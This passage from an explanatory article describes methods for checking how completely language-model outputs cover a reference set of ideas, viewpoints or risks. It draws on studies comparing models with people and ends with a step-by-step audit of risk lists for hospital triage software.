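Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, use this formula to estimate how many useful instructions their search for better prompts has not yet found. They say the estimate covers only instructions that their sampling method could still find, and even within that limit it is a minimum. Żatuchin applied a version of the formula to Perplexity's Sonar, a model with web search, and got a median completeness of 100 percent across 50 questions. But on 32 of those questions, at least one organization had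 appeared in only one run. On 12 of those 32, exactly one organization had appeared once and none had appeared twice, so the formula added nothing to the count.

These estimates are better at revealing gaps than at ruling them out. If two personas' lists hardly overlap, a lot is probably missing. If they overlap heavily, either the combined list is nearly complete or both personas miss the same things, and the overlap doesn't show which.

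A second list from a different kind of source makes the method more trustworthy. Suppose a hospital's incident reports describe 20 separate risks and the personas' list contains 8 of them. If the reports are a fair sample of what can go wrong, the personas' list covers about 40 percent of it. With only 20 risks, the 95 percent interval runs from 19 to 64 percent, but even at the upper end the list is far from complete. The second list doesn't need to be exhaustive, as long as the risks it omits are largely unrelated to the ones the model omits.

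### Comparing models with people

Yang, Wenger and So (2026) made the most thorough comparison with people's answers in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*. They used three tasks: finding uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated words, and writing a Harry Potter story of 200 to 250 words. They randomly split the human answers to each task into two equal groups. One group served as the reference, and the other showed how much of the reference an equal number of new human answers would cover.

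A reference answer counts as covered if a new answer lies close enough to it, as in Xiao and colleagues' persona test. Here, "close enough" means within the typical embedding distance from a human answer to its fifteenth-nearest human neighbour. For example, suppose the reference contains "lasso cattle", "lasso cows and steer", "create a swing" and "wear it as a belt". If a model suggests lassoing cattle and making a swing, it covers the first three.

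Yang and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, each at a low and a high temperature, for a total of ten configurations. The table shows the percentage of reference answers that each source covered.

| | Rope | Unrelated words | Fan fiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89 | 89 | 89 |
| Average configuration | 35 | 39 | 47 |
| Best configuration | 62 | 67 | 55 |
| All ten pooled, same number of answers | 56 | 68 | 54 |
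| All ten pooled, ten times as many answers | 74 | 79 | 69 |

With the same number of answers, the pool did better than the average configuration but no better overall than the best one. This comparison puts pooling at a slight disadvantage, because half of the pool ran at the low temperature, which reduced coverage on every task. A pool of the five models at only the high temperature might have done better. But the full pool covered less than the people did, even with ten times as many answers.

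The models did worst on unusual answers. Yang and colleagues ranked the reference answers from central to peripheral, mainly by how far each was from the others. On the rope task, the best configuration overall covered 70 percent as much as people did, but only 41 percent as much among the most peripheral 30 percent of answers. The figures were about 75 and 24 percent for unrelated words, and 62 and 41 percent for fan fiction.

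Asking more often didn't fix this. When the researchers collected ten times as many answers from both the model and people, the model's coverage of peripheral rope answers fell from 51 to 41 percent of the human level, and it also fell on the other two tasks. A model covers more of the unusual answers as it gives more responses, but human coverage grows faster as more people respond. This is compatible with Terwiesch and colleagues' finding that a long enough list from GPT-4o comes close to the *typical* student idea.

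The experiment also shows that the variety of a model's answers is an unreliable guide to how much of the human range they cover. Across the ten configurations, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.7 for the rope and the unrelated words, but only 0.35 for fan fiction. With other encoders, the fan fiction correlation rose to 0.65 and 0.78. Ten configurations are too few for precise estimates.

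Yang and colleagues tested no personas and no leading commercial models, so the gap may be a different size for either. The embedding match is also rough. Two people and two language models judged a sample of the pairs, and on average they called 77 percent of the covered rope pairs clearly similar, compared with 23 percent of the uncovered ones. For fan fiction, they judged only 32 percent of the covered pairs to have clearly similar events, so a covered story usually shares a similar setting or theme with its match, but not the same plot.

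Reading the missed answers can be more useful than the score. Of the human stories that one model missed, 19 percent included characters from outside Harry Potter, compared with 10 percent of those it covered. The missed stories also contained more sentence fragments. These differences may be partly due to the prompt, which asked for a complete Harry Potter story, while the human texts were short works posted on a fan site.

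### Comparing viewpoints

When the question is about values, the reference has to contain viewpoints instead of ideas. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected viewpoints from 1,208 people in the United States. Each person answered three of 60 questions on subjects such as gun control, religion and family. They wrote down their own view, rated from 1 to 5 how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on statements by other participants.

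The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer covers a viewpoint if that group rates it at least 4 on average, and its score is the share of viewpoints it covers.

Their example is a question about gun control with six viewpoints. An answer that represents only the call for stricter laws (61 percent of participants) and one mixed position (5 percent) scores 2/6, or 0.33. If each viewpoint is weighted by how many people hold it, the score is 0.66. The unweighted score is more useful for finding omissions, because the weighted one can be high even when an answer leaves out most of the minority views.

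The eight models' average coverage score was 0.39. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight answers represented it raised the score to 0.687, which still left out nearly a third of the viewpoints. One model answering eight times might have produced some of that increase. Chance also raises the pooled score. Each question had about 60 participants and roughly six viewpoints, so a typical viewpoint group had only about ten people. With so few people, the highest of eight averages will sometimes reach 4 by luck. But a low score doesn't prove that a model can't express a viewpoint, because each answer was a single reply to an ordinary question.

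*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) splits comments from natural discussions into separate claims and checks how many of those claims a model covers. Models covered fewer claims when the prompt revealed what the user believed. A team that opens its prompt with "we think the triage software is safe" may therefore get a narrower list of risks.

The review *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) calls for a validity check here too, and notes that the result depends on who proposed the reference viewpoints and who judged them defensible. Poole-Dayan and colleagues' study could not count a view as missing if none of the roughly 60 Americans who answered the question held it.

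### Incident records and checklists

For a question about risks, records of past failures can be a better reference than opinions, because they include problems that nobody thought of in advance and that a brainstorm tends to miss. However, they only include failures that someone noticed and reported. If the software ranks a patient too low and she gives up waiting and goes home, her case may never appear in a report.

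Published incidents can also make a model look better than it is, because they may be in its training data. A hospital's unpublished reports are a harder test. If the software is new, reports about the previous triage process are still useful, since many of the ways to overlook a sick patient existed before the software.

Expert checklists can cover failures that haven't happened yet, but their entries are often too general for scoring. An entry like "poor data quality" would match almost any list of risks, so the team should first turn it into specific risks, such as a blood-pressure cuff that sends the previous patient's reading. The people who write the checklist can also forget the same groups that a model forgets, as the differing stakeholder lists for medical software showed.

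### An audit for the triage software

A small team could check its own list of risks in a few days:

1. **Fix the reference before running any prompts.** The team collects incident reports and complaints, and asks perhaps six people to list risks separately. A triage nurse, a paramedic, a receptionist, an interpreter and two former patients would be a reasonable start. They shouldn't see any model's answers yet, because a ready-made list would steer their thinking.
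2. **Run the equal-budget baseline.** For example, the team could run the plain prompt 60 times, 20 personas three times each, and a second model 60 times, all with the same length limit. A second batch of 60 plain runs serves as a control. None of the prompts should mention the reference or the team's own opinion of the software.
3. **Count new valid points for each persona and each model.** After a blind merge and a validity check, the team counts the points that would disappear if it dropped a given persona or model. Adding the personas one at a time would be misleading, because the earliest would get the credit for everything they share with later ones.
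4. **Compare the pool with the reference.** The team marks which reference risks the pool contains and reads through the rest. Valid points that appear only in the pool go into the reference for next time.
5. **Ask people what is absent.** The people from the first step, and some who weren't involved, now see the merged list and say what it leaves out.

Suppose the reference contains 50 risks. The plain runs find 25 of them, the personas add 6 and the second model adds 4, which leaves 15. If those 15 have nothing in common, a few more personas or another model may find some of them. If 10 of them concern patients who arrive by ambulance, the question is probably too narrow, and the team should rewrite it before doing more runs.
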